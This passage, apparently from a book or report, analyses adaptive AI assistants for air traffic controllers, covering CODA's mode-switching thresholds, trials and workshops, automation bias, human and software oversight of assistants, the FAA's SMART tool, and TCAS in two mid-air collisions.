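where *X*<sub>c</sub> is the current level, *X*<sub>p</sub> is the predicted level, and the weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>p</sub> add up to 1. A larger weight on the prediction brings help earlier, but also brings more help for peaks that never arrive. The overall score *S* is the largest of the three results.

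The assistant moves up or down one mode at a time by applying thresholds and minimum times to *S*. Each pair of neighbouring modes has its own two thresholds. Moving up to Proactive-Strong also requires the software to have enough confidence in the value of *M*.

Engineers call the gap between an upper and a lower threshold hysteresis. It is useful here because the assistant's help can lower the score that triggered that help, if the tasks it takes no longer count towards *L*. With a single threshold, the assistant would then hand the tasks straight back, which would raise the score again.

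The gap between the two thresholds has to be wide enough to absorb jumps in the score. With weights of 0.4 for the current level and 0.6 for the predicted one, a one-level change in the prediction changes the score by 0.6. If current traffic is medium and the forecast alternates between medium and high, the score alternates between 2.0 and 2.6. Thresholds of 2.5 and 2.1 would be too close together, because the score would cross both each time the forecast changed.

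The minimum duration filters out brief fluctuations that get past the gap. It also keeps the assistant from reacting to a burst of work that will end before the controller has read the notification. Stepping down must take at least as long as stepping up, so that a short lull doesn't remove help in the middle of a busy period. The drawback is that a suddenly overloaded controller has to wait for the minimum duration to pass before the assistant does more.

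The condition on *M* applies only to Proactive-Strong, where silence counts as consent. A veto protects the controller only if she is alert enough to read the notice and has time to respond, so it makes sense to require some evidence of her state first. Without that evidence, the assistant can still make recommendations. The sensors therefore have a smaller role than the project first planned. Its stated aim in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* (2025) was to allocate tasks based on both physiological measurements and traffic.

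### A rise in traffic, minute by minute

Veyrié and colleagues leave the numbers to later calibration, so the ones here are invented. The weights are again 0.4 and 0.6. The score must reach 2.0 for the assistant to enter Proactive-Light and 2.5 for it to enter Proactive-Strong. The score must fall to 1.9 for the assistant to leave Proactive-Strong and to 1.3 for it to leave Proactive-Light. Moving up a mode takes one minute and moving down takes two. The timer restarts after each change of mode.

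| Time | Traffic now / predicted | *S*<sub>T</sub> | *S*<sub>L</sub> | *S*<sub>M</sub> | *S* | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1 / 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Manual |
| 09:04 | 2 / 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | Manual, clock starts |
| 09:05 | 2 / 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | Proactive-Light |
| 09:06 | 2 / 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | Proactive-Strong |
| 09:12 | 3 / 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | no signal | 3.0 | depends on the reading of the rules |

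At 09:04, traffic is medium and the software predicts that it will soon be high, so the traffic score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. A minute later, the assistant proposes to take a transponder code change. The flight's card appears on the screen between the controller's task column and the assistant's, and the controller approves. At 09:06 the score is still 2.6 and the reading of *M* is reliable, so the assistant may now act without asking first. It moves the next code change into its own column, with a short explanation, such as high predicted traffic, and a button that lets the controller take the task back.

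Suppose the predicted peak never comes, and traffic stays medium now and in the forecast. The score falls to 2.0, which is above 1.9, so the assistant stays in Proactive-Strong. If the forecast had never been high, the same score would have brought the assistant only to Proactive-Light. Hysteresis makes the mode depend on the past as well as the present, so a controller cannot work out the mode from current traffic alone. This is a good reason to show the mode at all times, as the design requires.

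### One high score is enough

In the example, the controller is coping well and has few tasks waiting. The sensors are working properly and show a low need for support. Within two minutes, the assistant is taking tasks without asking, because the traffic score alone is high. The reliable reading of *M* even contributes to this, since the rule depends on whether the software classes the reading as reliable, not on whether it is high or low.

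Taking the largest score doesn't match how Veyrié and colleagues describe the policy elsewhere, because it doesn't require a combination of conditions. They write that high traffic can support a move to Proactive-Strong when combined with high task demand and reliable information about the operator. In their illustration, the assistant reaches that mode when traffic and task load are high and the controller has little capacity left.

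There is a case for the simpler rule, which needs only one high score, because it misses fewer overloads. Suppose each score misses a real overload 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated. All three then miss it only 0.1% of the time, whereas a rule that needs two high scores out of three misses it 2.8% of the time. However, the simpler rule raises more false alarms. If each score is wrongly high in 5% of minutes, at least one is wrongly high in about 14% of them, and at least two in less than 1%. In practice traffic and task load rise together, so the difference between the rules would be smaller.

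An unnecessary recommendation takes the controller only a glance and a click to dismiss, but an unnecessary takeover removes a task she may have been planning around. Designers could therefore keep using the highest score to trigger Proactive-Light but require two high scores for Proactive-Strong. In the example, the second-highest score at 09:06 is 1.6, so the assistant would have stayed in Proactive-Light.

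*M* can also trigger escalation on its own, which is a problem with more than the formula. The index merges workload with fatigue and vigilance, so an overloaded controller and a drowsy one may both have a high *M*. Under the largest-score rule, CODA would then take work away from both. The overloaded controller does need fewer tasks, but the drowsy one may need more on a quiet night, which was the principle behind the vigilance system that Di Flumeri tested.

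### When the operator monitor fails at the peak

At 09:12, traffic is high and likely to stay high when the headset loses contact with the controller's scalp. The published rules allow more than one outcome.

Veyrié and colleagues write that without a reliable *M* the assistant goes no higher than Proactive-Light, or stays in Manual if the organisation has configured it that way. Their illustration also allows recommendations without *M*. In their list of transitions, however, losing *M* triggers both the drop from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light and the drop from Proactive-Light to Manual, and neither has a minimum duration. Software that followed the list literally would go down both steps at once and leave the controller with all the work.

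The assistant would not stay in Manual, because the rule for leaving it requires only a high score, and *S* is 3.0. After a minute the assistant would return to Proactive-Light, then drop back to Manual because *M* was still missing. The controller would see recommendations appear and vanish about once a minute until somebody fixed the headset. Programmers could prevent this by making the assistant respond only once to each loss of *M*. A loss during Proactive-Strong would then leave the controller with recommendations, while a loss during Proactive-Light would remove them until another minute had passed.

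A return to Manual has advantages. Its meaning is clear, it leaves no half-working assistant to supervise, and every controller knows how to do the returned tasks. It is also the right response if the traffic data are faulty, because *T* and *L* would then be wrong, and so would the recommendations based on them.

But a loose electrode is no evidence that the controller needs less help. Speech and movement disturb brain signals, so the monitor may well fail more often when she is busy. Suppose the signal disappears when she is busiest, while the assistant is holding eight tasks that take 15 seconds each. Taking them back gives her two minutes of extra work, and she first has to find out how far the assistant had got with each one. For example, it may have sent a handover request to the next sector and still be waiting for the reply.

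If only the operator monitor has failed, dropping to Proactive-Light is therefore safer at peak traffic, provided that the tasks the assistant has already taken on do not all return to the controller at once. The assistant could finish the tasks it has started, offer the rest back one at a time and take on nothing new without approval. Once traffic has thinned, returning to Manual would do little harm. The assistant should also make few recommendations at the peak, because they take time to read. Veyrié and colleagues have not yet set the thresholds, durations and conditions for changing mode, so the design is still easy to correct.

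If managers assign the sector more aircraft because CODA is there, neither Manual nor Proactive-Light leaves the controller with a load she could handle alone. The safe number of aircraft would have to be the number she can manage after the assistant fails.

### What the controllers asked for

The team used two further methods to examine the policy before anyone used it. There are 3⁶ = 729 possible configurations, because each of the three indices has a current and a predicted level, and each level can take three values. To make these easier to review, Veyrié and colleagues trained a decision tree, in which each path is a series of simple questions that ends in a recommendation to increase, decrease or keep the level of automation. They limited each path to about four questions. A tree of that depth has at most 16 end points, so each rule covers at least 45 configurations on average.

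A safety analyst can read 16 rules in an afternoon, and the assistant can show the controller the rule behind a change. But compressing the threshold rules into a tree loses detail. With the invented thresholds above, confirming that no score reaches 2.5 can require checking all six levels, which four questions cannot do. Anyone who approves the tree is therefore approving an approximation of the threshold rules that would run at the controller's desk.

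The other method was an online questionnaire. Project partners, engineering and controller students, and expert controllers looked at combinations of traffic, task load and operator state and chose what the automation should do. The team used the resulting 215 judged situations to look for differences between the designers' assumptions and other people's expectations. Many respondents had helped build the system or had never worked as controllers, and Veyrié and colleagues do not treat the answers as proof that the rules are acceptable.

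They give more weight to three workshops held in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight expert controllers took part, all instructors with more than 15 years of experience, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. In the first workshop, participants looked for tasks that an assistant might take on and situations in which it should not intervene. In the second and third, which had two expert controllers each, participants criticised successive prototypes.

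The sharpest criticism was of the veto, which gave controllers five seconds to stop the prototype from taking over a task. One participant called this "much too short", and those who commented favoured ten seconds or preferably fifteen. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before the assistant started it. A longer window helps, but it doesn't give controllers more attention to spare. If the assistant took six tasks in one minute, a controller would have to check one every ten seconds, however long each veto stayed open.

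Controllers plan several minutes ahead, so they also wanted the time bar to show which mode the assistant would be in five or six minutes later. One described three minutes as uncomfortable. The time bar could give that much warning of a mode change caused by rising traffic, but not of one caused by a sensor failure, which happens suddenly and is the hardest kind to adjust to.

The controllers wanted very little information about their own mental state, such as the single word "FATIGUE" when it mattered, with details available on request. They suggested that the system alert a supervisor if someone was overloaded or exhausted. They asked for CODA's information on the radar screen itself, with a symbol beside any value the assistant had changed. They warned that they would lose time if they had to keep checking the system, and that heavy use would weaken their skills.

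These requirements are valuable because they come from people who know the work, but eight instructors from one school cannot represent all European controllers, and a workshop cannot show how controllers behave in peak traffic. Veyrié and colleagues do not claim to have measured any improvement in workload, situation awareness or safety.

### The trial in Madrid

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025), a conference presentation, describes a separate trial that the team ran to collect measurements. Four controllers in Madrid handled simulated traffic from 17 to 21 March 2025. Traffic rose gradually in one scenario, declined in another, and had two sudden peaks in a third. The assistant worked at two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, the controller had to approve its proposals, while at the higher level it took over flights automatically and the controller could take them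 back.

The tested system differed a good deal from the 2026 design. CODA's *D6.2 Description of the final validation platform* (2025) explains that the assistant offered to take whole flights between two and five minutes before they entered the sector. This was a much larger transfer than a code change or a reminder, because handling a whole flight includes giving instructions that can affect separation. The "AI" that handled these flights was another human controller at a second console. Researchers use this arrangement, called a Wizard of Oz set-up, to study how people would work with a machine that does not exist yet.

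The trigger was also simpler: a basic algorithm decided when to offer help. The team could not connect it to the simulator because extracting live data made the simulator unstable, so a tablet application recorded the controller's actions instead. Each controller wore a headset with eight electrodes and a second device that measured pulse and skin conductance, and the system updated its estimate of her state once a minute. The calibration came from recordings made in November 2024, four months before the trial, which is a long gap given how much brain signals change between days.

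Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which he attributes partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to the need to monitor the aircraft that the AI was handling. Efficiency improved slightly, but there were no measurable gains in costs or in the number of aircraft handled. Bonelli nevertheless writes in his slides that CODA will probably allow capacity to increase.

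The slides give the direction of these results but not their size, and only four controllers took part. Even if all four had improved on some measure, chance alone would produce that result in one of every 16 such trials. With so few controllers, the lack of a significant change in workload is also weak evidence that workload stayed the same. In July, CODA (2025) announced "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue". The announcement covers an earlier workshop and a small simulation as well as the Madrid trial, but it describes workload more favourably than Bonelli's account of the largest test does.

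Fewer conflicts at the peak would matter most for a safety claim, but the obvious explanation is that a second qualified controller was handling some of the traffic. Two people can be expected to manage a busy sector better than one, so the result would be weak evidence about an AI assistant or the value of adjusting its help to the controller's state. Veyrié and colleagues propose comparing the adaptive system with versions that stay in one mode throughout, a comparison that the Toulouse and Delft experiments also lacked.

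CODA's prediction model calculates the controller's future workload from the list of flights under her control. When she hands a flight to the AI, it leaves the list and the model recalculates the prediction. But according to Bonelli, she kept watching those flights, which was one reason her workload did not fall. The model can therefore predict relief that she doesn't feel, and a policy that relies on the prediction may withdraw help too early. This breaks the independence assumption, because helping the controller changes the prediction that is supposed to show whether the help worked.

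A trained colleague stood in for the automation and handled the delegated flights, so the four controllers never had to deal with the mistakes that real software would make.

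## Controllers who must catch the errors of an AI assistant

An AI assistant will sometimes overlook a conflict or recommend a bad clearance. In most designs, the controller has to catch these errors in work she didn't do, usually while doing her own tasks.

### Worse than having no aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with software that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed Free Flight, a plan in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take the main responsibility for staying clear of each other. Controllers would manage the flow and step in only if two aircraft came too close. The study used this setting because recommendations at the time favoured it. Monitoring is hard under Free Flight because a controller who hasn't issued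 the clearances has fewer clues about where each aircraft will go next.

In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict that the aid missed than when they worked by hand.

An aid with this effect can still reduce the total number of missed conflicts. Suppose a controller finds 90% of conflicts unaided. With an aid that flags 95% of conflicts, she deals with 99% of the flagged ones but finds only half of the others. She then handles 96.6% of all conflicts, and her misses fall by about two thirds. More than 70% of the remaining misses are conflicts the aid failed to flag. For the same controller, an aid that flagged fewer than about 82% of conflicts would increase the number of misses.

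The result depends heavily on how many unflagged conflicts the controller finds, and only an experiment in which the aid fails can measure that. The calculation also treats all conflicts as equally hard, but software probably misses the unusual ones, such as those caused by a pilot turning early to avoid a storm, and these may be hard for the controller to find too.

### Complacency and automation bias

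Complacent operators check an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias leads to errors of omission, where a controller overlooks a conflict because no warning appeared, and errors of commission, where she issues a clearance because the software recommended it, even though the radar screen shows it is wrong.

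*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, traces both complacency and automation bias to attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

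These findings suggest that telling controllers to be careful is unlikely to solve the problem. If an aid has been right 500 times in a row, a controller with a busy screen has good reason to look elsewhere and will usually work better for it. The findings are a particular concern for adaptive automation, which gives the software more to do when the controller is busiest and has the least attention left for checking it. CODA's limits on what its assistant may take over reduce the damage from a bad action, but they don't make the controller any more likely to notice it.

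Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In CODA's strongest mode, an action goes ahead unless the controller decides to stop it and clicks to do so.

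People can also trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Automation bias occurred in 3.9% of cases among the cadets and 9.0% among the public, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. A controller who rejects good advice loses the benefit of the assistant and, under pressure, may replace a sound solution with a worse one. The experiment covered only errors of commission. It did not test whether people overlook a problem when the software gives no warning, which is the error that a conflict aid makes more likely.

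### What later experiments found

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) studied a mixed airspace in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. With a reliable aid, controllers detected more conflicts, and sooner, than they did manually. With an imperfect aid, their performance on the main task fell significantly. They also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. This suggests that they had noticed its flaws, but their performance still fell. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than one that gave false alarms, although the difference was marginal.

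A later experiment by the same two researchers produced results more favourable to imperfect aids. It is one of 12 studies that Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined in *Separation Management* for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. Certified controllers did about as well with an aid that caught two thirds of conflicts and gave no false alarms as they did with no aid. They did moderately better with an aid that caught every conflict, even though a quarter of its alerts were false. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, a study with 24 participants, examines software that also recommends a solution and, judging by its title, found benefits.

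Rein and colleagues fitted a line to 34 comparisons of performance with and without an aid, taken from all 12 studies. The line crosses from harm to benefit where the aid is right 65% of the time. An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon put this point at 70%. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer estimate runs from 39% to 72%, and only two of the 12 studies found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate.

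The 65% figure is also not a safety standard, because it describes performance averaged over all events, including the many in which the aid is right, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman looked at a conflict the aid got wrong. Participants in the combined studies could also see all the raw data and knew from training or instructions that the aid made mistakes. A controller whose assistant has worked perfectly for a year knows only in theory that it makes mistakes.

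In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) examined how much the type of help matters. They trained 204 students to control a simplified sector that typically held eight aircraft. For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions failed on the same six of 30 conflicts.

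The students who only had highlighting were faster to resolve the conflicts the software missed. They had to keep judging pairs of aircraft throughout the session, which probably kept them more aware of the traffic. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found exceptions, which fits Wickens's doubts about the conventional wisdom. The failure rate in their study, one in five, was also far higher than anyone would accept in a control room. If an assistant failed only once a month, controllers would have much less reason to keep checking for errors.

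The simulation paused every three minutes so that students could rate their own workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. When students rated their workload or fatigue higher than was usual for them, they then resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed. This supports the prediction assumption more directly than the brain-signal experiments do, because the outcome was whether a person caught the automation's failure. But an earlier experiment with the same task found no effect of workload, and its results for trust were also different. Students whose trust had risen responded more slowly in the earlier experiment but resolved more conflicts in the newer one. Controllers also cannot pause real traffic to fill in a questionnaire.

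If the effect of workload is real, it limits what an adaptive assistant should take over. A busy controller benefits when software takes over routine tasks. If the software also takes over finding conflicts, she has to catch its failures while she is busy, when she is least likely to do so.

### Two AI agents take the trainees' test

One question is how often the controller would have to step in. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, using tests adapted from those for new controllers at NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control. Both agents work alone and make the decisions that CODA leaves to the controller.

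Hawk and Falcon were both prototypes. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising level sooner. Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and levels. It searches for safe and efficient paths with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its plans and builds on the better ones.

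They controlled traffic in BluebirdDT, a digital twin (a detailed software model) of British airspace. The exercises came from NATS's five-month basic course and took place in Medway, a fictional training sector. About 30 exercises were available for practice, and the test exercises stayed hidden, as they do for human students. To check the simulator, the researchers fed it instructions from real training sessions and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. Average horizontal errors were about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In every test exercise, fewer than 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the tolerance of 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, and the researchers checked those aircraft by hand.

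Human trainees must show six competencies. The agents' test covered safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but left out communication and human factors. The agents sent instructions through a software interface instead of speaking to pilots. The agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance, and the researchers could switch off the wind if an agent could not handle it. The test also excluded aircraft without a working transponder.

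Each agent worked through three 30-minute exercises. Instructors watched, wrote a report on each run and graded each competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then gave the final grades based on all the reports. A candidate needs "satisfactory" in every competency to pass.

| Satisfactory in: | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | no | no | no | yes |
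| Hawk, January 2025 | no | no | no | no |
| Hawk, August 2025 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Hawk improved because its developers acted on specific criticism. In January it failed to bring three aircraft to their agreed exit levels, and one missed by enough to affect two other sectors. The developers changed the rules, and in August every aircraft left at the right level. They also made Hawk identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, which raised its grade for planning.

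The safety grades need some explanation, because the assessors' comments record no loss of separation by either agent. NATS teaches controllers to ensure separation as well as maintain it, by giving clearances that would keep aircraft apart without further instructions, whatever the wind or the pilot's response time. For example, one aircraft may need to climb through the level of another that will cross its path in five minutes. At the usual rate, it would be well above the other by then, but it might climb slowly. A controller who ensures separation therefore stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. Hawk's assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. Falcon's assessor noted several situations in which the agent did not ensure safety.

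Both agents would therefore have scored perfectly on a count of lost separations. The instructors found weaknesses that had not yet caused harm, and their grades were reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people.

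The test provides much less evidence about rare situations. Each agent's assessment lasted 90 minutes, far less than the 27 hours that were already too few in Kaber's experiment. To show with 95% confidence that losses of separation occur less than once in 10,000 hours, an agent would need about 30,000 hours without one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because conflicts are more frequent in the exercises than in ordinary traffic. But these are the conflicts that instructors expect and want to teach, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would handle a radar fault or a pilot who misunderstands an instruction.

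Human trainees face a similar gap between the exam and the job, but examiners can reasonably assume that a person who passes will also understand a pilot who reports smoke in the cabin. They can't assume this of Hawk, whose rules cover only the situations its developers anticipated. Human trainees who pass also get further training before they work alone.

The kind of error the agent made is the most worrying detail for a controller who has to supervise one, because nothing on the screen looks wrong when two aircraft stay apart but the agent hasn't ensured that they would. The instructors noticed because their only task was to watch. The test did not include a controller who supervised an agent while handling her own traffic, so it doesn't show whether she would have caught any of Hawk's seven errors.

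### Dividing the job of oversight

If one controller cannot catch every error, other people can share the job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. They are motivated partly by the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a stricter test than whether someone has the means to intervene.

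They describe three ways in which oversight can achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person has to recognise bad output that the system presents as normal. In synergy, the person has to correct the errors and leave the good output alone, so that the two together do better than either would alone. An air traffic controller who takes over when the assistant's screen goes blank is dealing with a handover. Noticing that Hawk had kept two aircraft apart without ensuring their separation would be error detection. Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment shows how an aid can make such errors harder to detect.

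The framework also divides oversight by time scale. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at results over days or weeks and leads to changes in the software, the training or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts.

In a control centre, the controller would provide the first kind, together with a supervisor who watches both the controllers and the systems. If controllers in three sectors reject similar recommendations within ten minutes, the supervisor can see that the software probably has a fault, although each controller may think the error is isolated. The supervisor can also move staff or switch the assistant off in every sector at once. But the supervisor is not an independent safeguard if her screen depends on the same data, and the 2010 review found automation bias in teams too.

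Systemic oversight could reveal whether controllers are still checking the assistant's actions. If they reverse one in 500, either the assistant is excellent or they have stopped looking, and managers can't tell which from the log alone. If specialists then review 500 actions and find five that needed reversing, the controllers are catching only about a fifth of the errors. Such a review comes too late for the aircraft involved, but it can show managers that the real-time check has become a formality.

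Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A controller needs enough understanding to recognise a bad action and enough control to stop it. The five-second veto in CODA's prototype let the controller stop an action but left hardly any time to understand it.

### Software that checks the assistant

Software doesn't get bored, so it could do part of the monitoring. A runtime check is a check that operates while the system is in use.

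The simplest check is a range check on the assistant's input. If an aircraft's reported altitude falls from 35,000 to 3,500 feet between two radar updates, a program can reject the value before the assistant uses it. A range check can also compare the situation with the conditions under which developers tested the assistant. If they tested it with up to 20 aircraft, the check can stop its recommendations when a twenty-first arrives. Range checks are easy to build and understand, but they miss any error that produces a plausible value. An aircraft recorded at 34,000 feet instead of 35,000 passes every range check, even though the error may hide a conflict with another aircraft. A strict traffic limit also turns the assistant off when traffic is heaviest, which is when controllers find it hardest to take back its tasks.

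A second kind of check tests the assistant's output. Before the controller sees a recommendation, or before the assistant acts on it, a separate program projects the resulting flight paths and looks for conflicts. By 2012, when Rein and colleagues described them, American en-route centres had two programs that could serve as models. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading and warns of a loss of separation expected within about two to three minutes. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and cleared routes, and looks up to 20 minutes ahead.

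The two methods fail in different circumstances. If an aircraft's flight plan includes a turn towards another aircraft in ten minutes, Conflict Probe can warn of the conflict now, while Conflict Alert cannot detect it until the aircraft turns. If a pilot misses a turn that would have kept two aircraft apart, a program that relies on the flight plan may be wrong, and the simple projection will be right. A check on an AI assistant is most useful when it also works by a different method, because a second copy of the assistant would mostly repeat its mistakes.

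Independent checks can give many false alarms. Controllers generally thought Conflict Probe gave too many, which made the FAA's researchers wary of adding it to the main radar screen. To measure its accuracy, FAA engineers took recorded traffic from the Washington centre and shifted the timing of flights to create conflicts, because controllers resolve most conflicts before they happen. In roughly 17,000 encounters, the program completely missed almost no conflicts, although some warnings came late.

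Whether the assistant was accurate enough depended on how Rein and colleagues counted its correct decisions. Its accuracy was above the whole confidence interval for the 65% threshold when they included every harmless pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they left those pairs out. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pairs, a program that flags 90 of 100 real conflicts and gives 200 false alarms classifies 97.9% of the pairs correctly, yet fewer than a third of its alerts are correct.

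A third option is a disagreement alarm, which alerts the controller when the assistant and an independent program reach different conclusions. If the assistant makes one bad recommendation in 1,000, and the program flags 95% of bad recommendations and 1% of good ones, then 1,000 recommendations would produce about one correct alarm and ten false ones. As with the overload detectors, the controller would soon learn that the alarm is usually wrong.

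The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the alarm. If the controller has to work out which program is right, she gets a difficult new task at short notice. It would be easier to withhold the disputed action automatically and leave the current clearances in place. This is safe if those clearances ensure separation in the sense that NATS teaches. If they only keep aircraft apart until the next instruction, withholding that instruction can cause a conflict.

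Agreement between the two programs can also mislead the controller. In the same example, if the programs' errors were unrelated, a bad recommendation would get past the checker about once in every 20,000 recommendations. If half of the assistant's bad recommendations came from faulty data that the checker also used and accepted, one would get through about once in every 1,900, or about ten times as often. The controller would see that the programs agreed, and probably only another source of information, such as a pilot reading back the actual altitude, would reveal the error.

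### SMART, a planning tool in national use

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), the most prominent AI system in American air traffic management, avoids much of this problem by doing a different job. Air Space Intelligence developed it under a broader 12-year, $875 million contract it won in June 2026. That month, Ryan (2026), in *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, described it as a platform to help traffic managers find congestion earlier in the planning process.

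SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where too many aircraft will need the same airspace. The FAA said that the tool would "identify potential conflicts before they occur" (Graham, 2026, *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*). This wording can be confusing because to a controller, a conflict means two particular aircraft on course to lose separation, whereas SMART's recommendations concern routes and schedules.

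According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), several people review the software's output before it can affect an aircraft. FAA specialists in Washington analyse its data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

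A bad recommendation thus has to get past three offices, where people have more time to check it than a controller with two converging aircraft. It can still affect safety indirectly. If SMART underestimates a sector's traffic and managers route more flights through it, the controller there has to handle the overload. The three approvals also offer less protection if each office assumes that the previous one has checked the forecast.

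The FAA launched SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the agency to suspend it until they had answers about safety evaluations, staff training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before the FAA used it nationwide.

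On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 en-route centres. It credited the tool with helping to find new routes for 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day. The figures measure efficiency, but they don't show how often the forecasts were wrong or whether any sector received more traffic than its controllers could handle. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

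## Two mid-air collisions and the alarms meant to prevent them

On 29 January 2025, twenty months before the FAA launched SMART around Washington, an airliner and an army helicopter collided beside Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet had collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. In both cases, one controller was covering positions meant for at least two people, and automatic alarms went off before the collision.

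Germany's federal accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed one collision almost second by second in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and the NTSB did the same for the other in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a last defence against collision that works without the controller. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. The delay of the reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply itself contains the altitude. TCAS tracks aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above or below. Every second it recalculates how long each one will take to reach its closest point. For two aircraft on a collision course, that time is roughly

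*t* = *d* / *v*

where *d* is the distance between them and *v* is the speed at which they are closing.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when this time falls below 48 seconds and the aircraft are likely to pass too close vertically. The pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft, but not manoeuvre yet. At 35 seconds TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend. At Überlingen, the jets were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots when the commands came, which left 36 seconds.

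TCAS is designed for pilots who begin to respond within five seconds, with a gentle pull or push of about a quarter of *g*, and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. In the 35 seconds available, this moves each aircraft about 710 feet, so two aircraft obeying opposite commands end up about 1,400 feet apart. If one pilot takes ten seconds to respond, the separation shrinks by only 125 feet, but if that pilot moves at the same rate in the wrong direction, it disappears. If the gap is not growing fast enough, TCAS can strengthen the command to 2,500 feet per minute, which allows the pilot only 2.5 seconds to react.

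TCAS issues no commands close to the ground. In a descending aircraft, commands stop at about 900 feet above the ground and spoken traffic advisories stop at 400 feet. According to the NTSB, the designers set the limits for commands because aircraft waiting on the ground kept triggering false commands in landing aircraft. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody has adjusted the limits.

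TCAS is adaptive automation triggered by a critical event. In ordinary flight, the controller decides an aircraft's level. When the time to closest approach falls below a threshold, software takes over that decision, whatever the controller's workload, and the pilots carry it out by hand. Under the international rules in force in 2002, once a crew had left their clearance to follow a TCAS command, the controller was no longer responsible for separating their aircraft from other traffic. After the crew reported the manoeuvre, the controller was not to change the aircraft's path until the conflict was over.

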